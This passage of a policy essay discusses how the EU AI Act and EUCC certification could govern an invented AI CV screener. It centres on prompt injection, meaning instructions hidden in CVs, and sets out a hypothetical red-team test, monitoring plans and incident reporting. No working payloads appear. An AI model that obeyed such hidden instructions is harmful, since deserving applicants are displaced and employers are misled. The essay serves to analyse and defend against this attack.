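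A defensible claim for the invented screener might read:

> Version 3.2 ranks applicants for office jobs from CVs in English. In March 2028 we tested whether applicants could get shortlisted by hiding instructions to the software in their CVs. We added known tricks to 3,000 CVs that had missed a shortlist, and 6 reached it. We are 95 per cent confident that tricks drawn from the same collection work fewer than 4 times in 1,000. Specialists who knew our design then spent three weeks looking for a new trick and found one that worked on 9 of 50 CVs. An expert can therefore beat the system, and so can anyone who learns the expert's method. The software can only record a score, and a recruiter must read every shortlisted CV before inviting anyone to an interview. We did not test other languages, false qualifications, dishonest staff or tampering with the language model. This claim expires on 31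 March 2029, or sooner if we change the software or its model, an employer uses the software for another purpose, or we learn of a trick that works more often.

An outsider can check this claim by repeating the random test with the same collection of tricks and similar CVs. If 30 of 3,000 CVs reached the shortlist, the provider could hardly defend its limit of 4 in 1,000. The claim also gives an employer the kind of information that Article 13 requires, including the circumstances in which the screener is likely to fail.

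### What ends the claim

A new model can be better at ranking applicants and worse at ignoring hidden instructions, so the old test results do not carry over. If the supplier hosts the model, it may update it without the screener's provider doing anything. Punzi and colleagues warn that providers who build on someone else's model may lack the information they need to demonstrate compliance. The amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the necessary information, technical access and other help. The screener's provider should use that agreement to secure advance notice of updates and time to test them.

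An update matters most legally if it is a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43 of the AI Act. Article 3 defines this as a change after the system goes on sale that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would not count, but replacing the scoring model without having planned for it could easily qualify. A provider can reduce the uncertainty by describing expected updates in the technical documentation, along with the tests each must pass. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 expressly exempts changes that the provider has determined in advance.

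The EUCC has a more detailed procedure, in which the certification body decides whether a change is minor or major. A major change leads to a new evaluation that reuses whatever results still apply. The manufacturer can also have its patching process assessed in advance, and may then install a patch for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still evaluating it. A similar procedure would suit AI, because a provider that had to wait months for approval might leave a known weakness unfixed.

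A newly published attack can make the claim false without changing the screener, so it is not a substantial modification. Under the EUCC, the manufacturer must analyse a potential vulnerability and, where applicable, calculate its attack potential. If an exploitable vulnerability has no remedy, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. The scheme also allows the laboratory to reassess an unchanged product against new threats. Under a December 2025 amendment by the European Commission, a failed reassessment should lead to withdrawal, possibly followed by a new certificate with a different scope. The AI Act has no equally specific procedure for new attacks, but a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

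A change of use can bring different attackers. If an employer used the screener to choose staff for redundancy, the people it scored would know the company, might have friends who could see the results, and would have more to lose. An employer that did this on its own initiative would probably become the provider under Article 25 and take on all of a provider's duties. The original provider would then have to tell the employer about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give the employer access for testing where relevant.

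Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes AI systems have clear boundaries when they go into use and a fairly stable level of risk afterwards. They are concerned with agents that adapt and act on their own. The screener does neither, but its risk can still change because its attackers learn. A fixed expiry date protects against changes that nobody notices, such as new tricks gradually becoming easier to find. The EUCC's usual limit of five years seems much too long for that purpose, and a year is easier to defend.

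### Monitoring and incident reports

The European Commission's *Article 72* page gives the rules on monitoring after sale. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether the system still complies. The provider also needs a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, three months before the rules apply to recruitment systems.

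The screener's plan could include scoring the same set of manipulated CVs every month to detect changes in the model. It could also track how often the parser finds text that does not appear on the page. A jump from 1 to 3 per cent of CVs in a week might mean that a trick is spreading. Where relevant, the monitoring must also cover interaction with other AI systems, which could include the chatbots that applicants use to write their CVs.

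These measures mostly find attempts that the safeguards have caught. An applicant whose attack succeeds looks strong until the employer reads the file closely or holds an interview. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, so the provider should require this feedback from employers in the contract. The provider could also ask employers to check a random sample of shortlisted files for hidden text.

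Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A company that builds a screener on its own general-purpose model generally reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

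Shortlisting one applicant who did not deserve it probably does not meet that definition, but a badly designed safeguard might. For example, some documents contain hidden descriptions for the screen-reading software that blind people use. An employer that automatically rejected every CV with hidden text could exclude blind applicants and breach equality law.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns. Such reporting may work poorly for hidden instructions. If the specialists' method spread, 180 undeserved places across dozens of employers might not lead to any mandatory reports. The provider's own monitoring would then be the only likely source of a warning.

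After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. For the screener, that means keeping a copy of the affected version, its logs and the CVs before installing a fix.

### Are such claims too narrow to reassure the public?

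A job applicant wants to know whether the screener will treat them fairly. The claim above covers one type of attack, in one language, for one year, and includes the caveat that an expert can succeed. Critics can reasonably object that this will not reassure the public, and that a provider chooses its own threat model and may choose one that its product handles well.

No provider has evidence that a language model resists every attack. A narrowly worded claim at least lets employers see what they are relying on and lets researchers show where it is wrong. Narrow wording does not answer the stronger part of the objection, that providers choose convenient threat models.

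Common Criteria has a partial remedy, the protection profile, which is a set of security requirements for a category of products, not tied to any one manufacturer's design. A profile for recruitment software could require every provider to test its product against hidden instructions in each language it is sold in, using the same definition of failure. Unions and disability groups could help decide what the profile should cover, and employers could compare products.

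Publishing test results would also help. ENISA publishes all EUCC certificates and their accompanying reports, and national authorities must check a sample of at least 4 per cent of certificates each year. Applicants have no comparable access to a CV screener's test results. Article 86 gives some people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the decision about them, but the explanation given to the applicant in 21st place would cover their own score and probably wouldn't reveal that someone above them had hidden an instruction in a CV.
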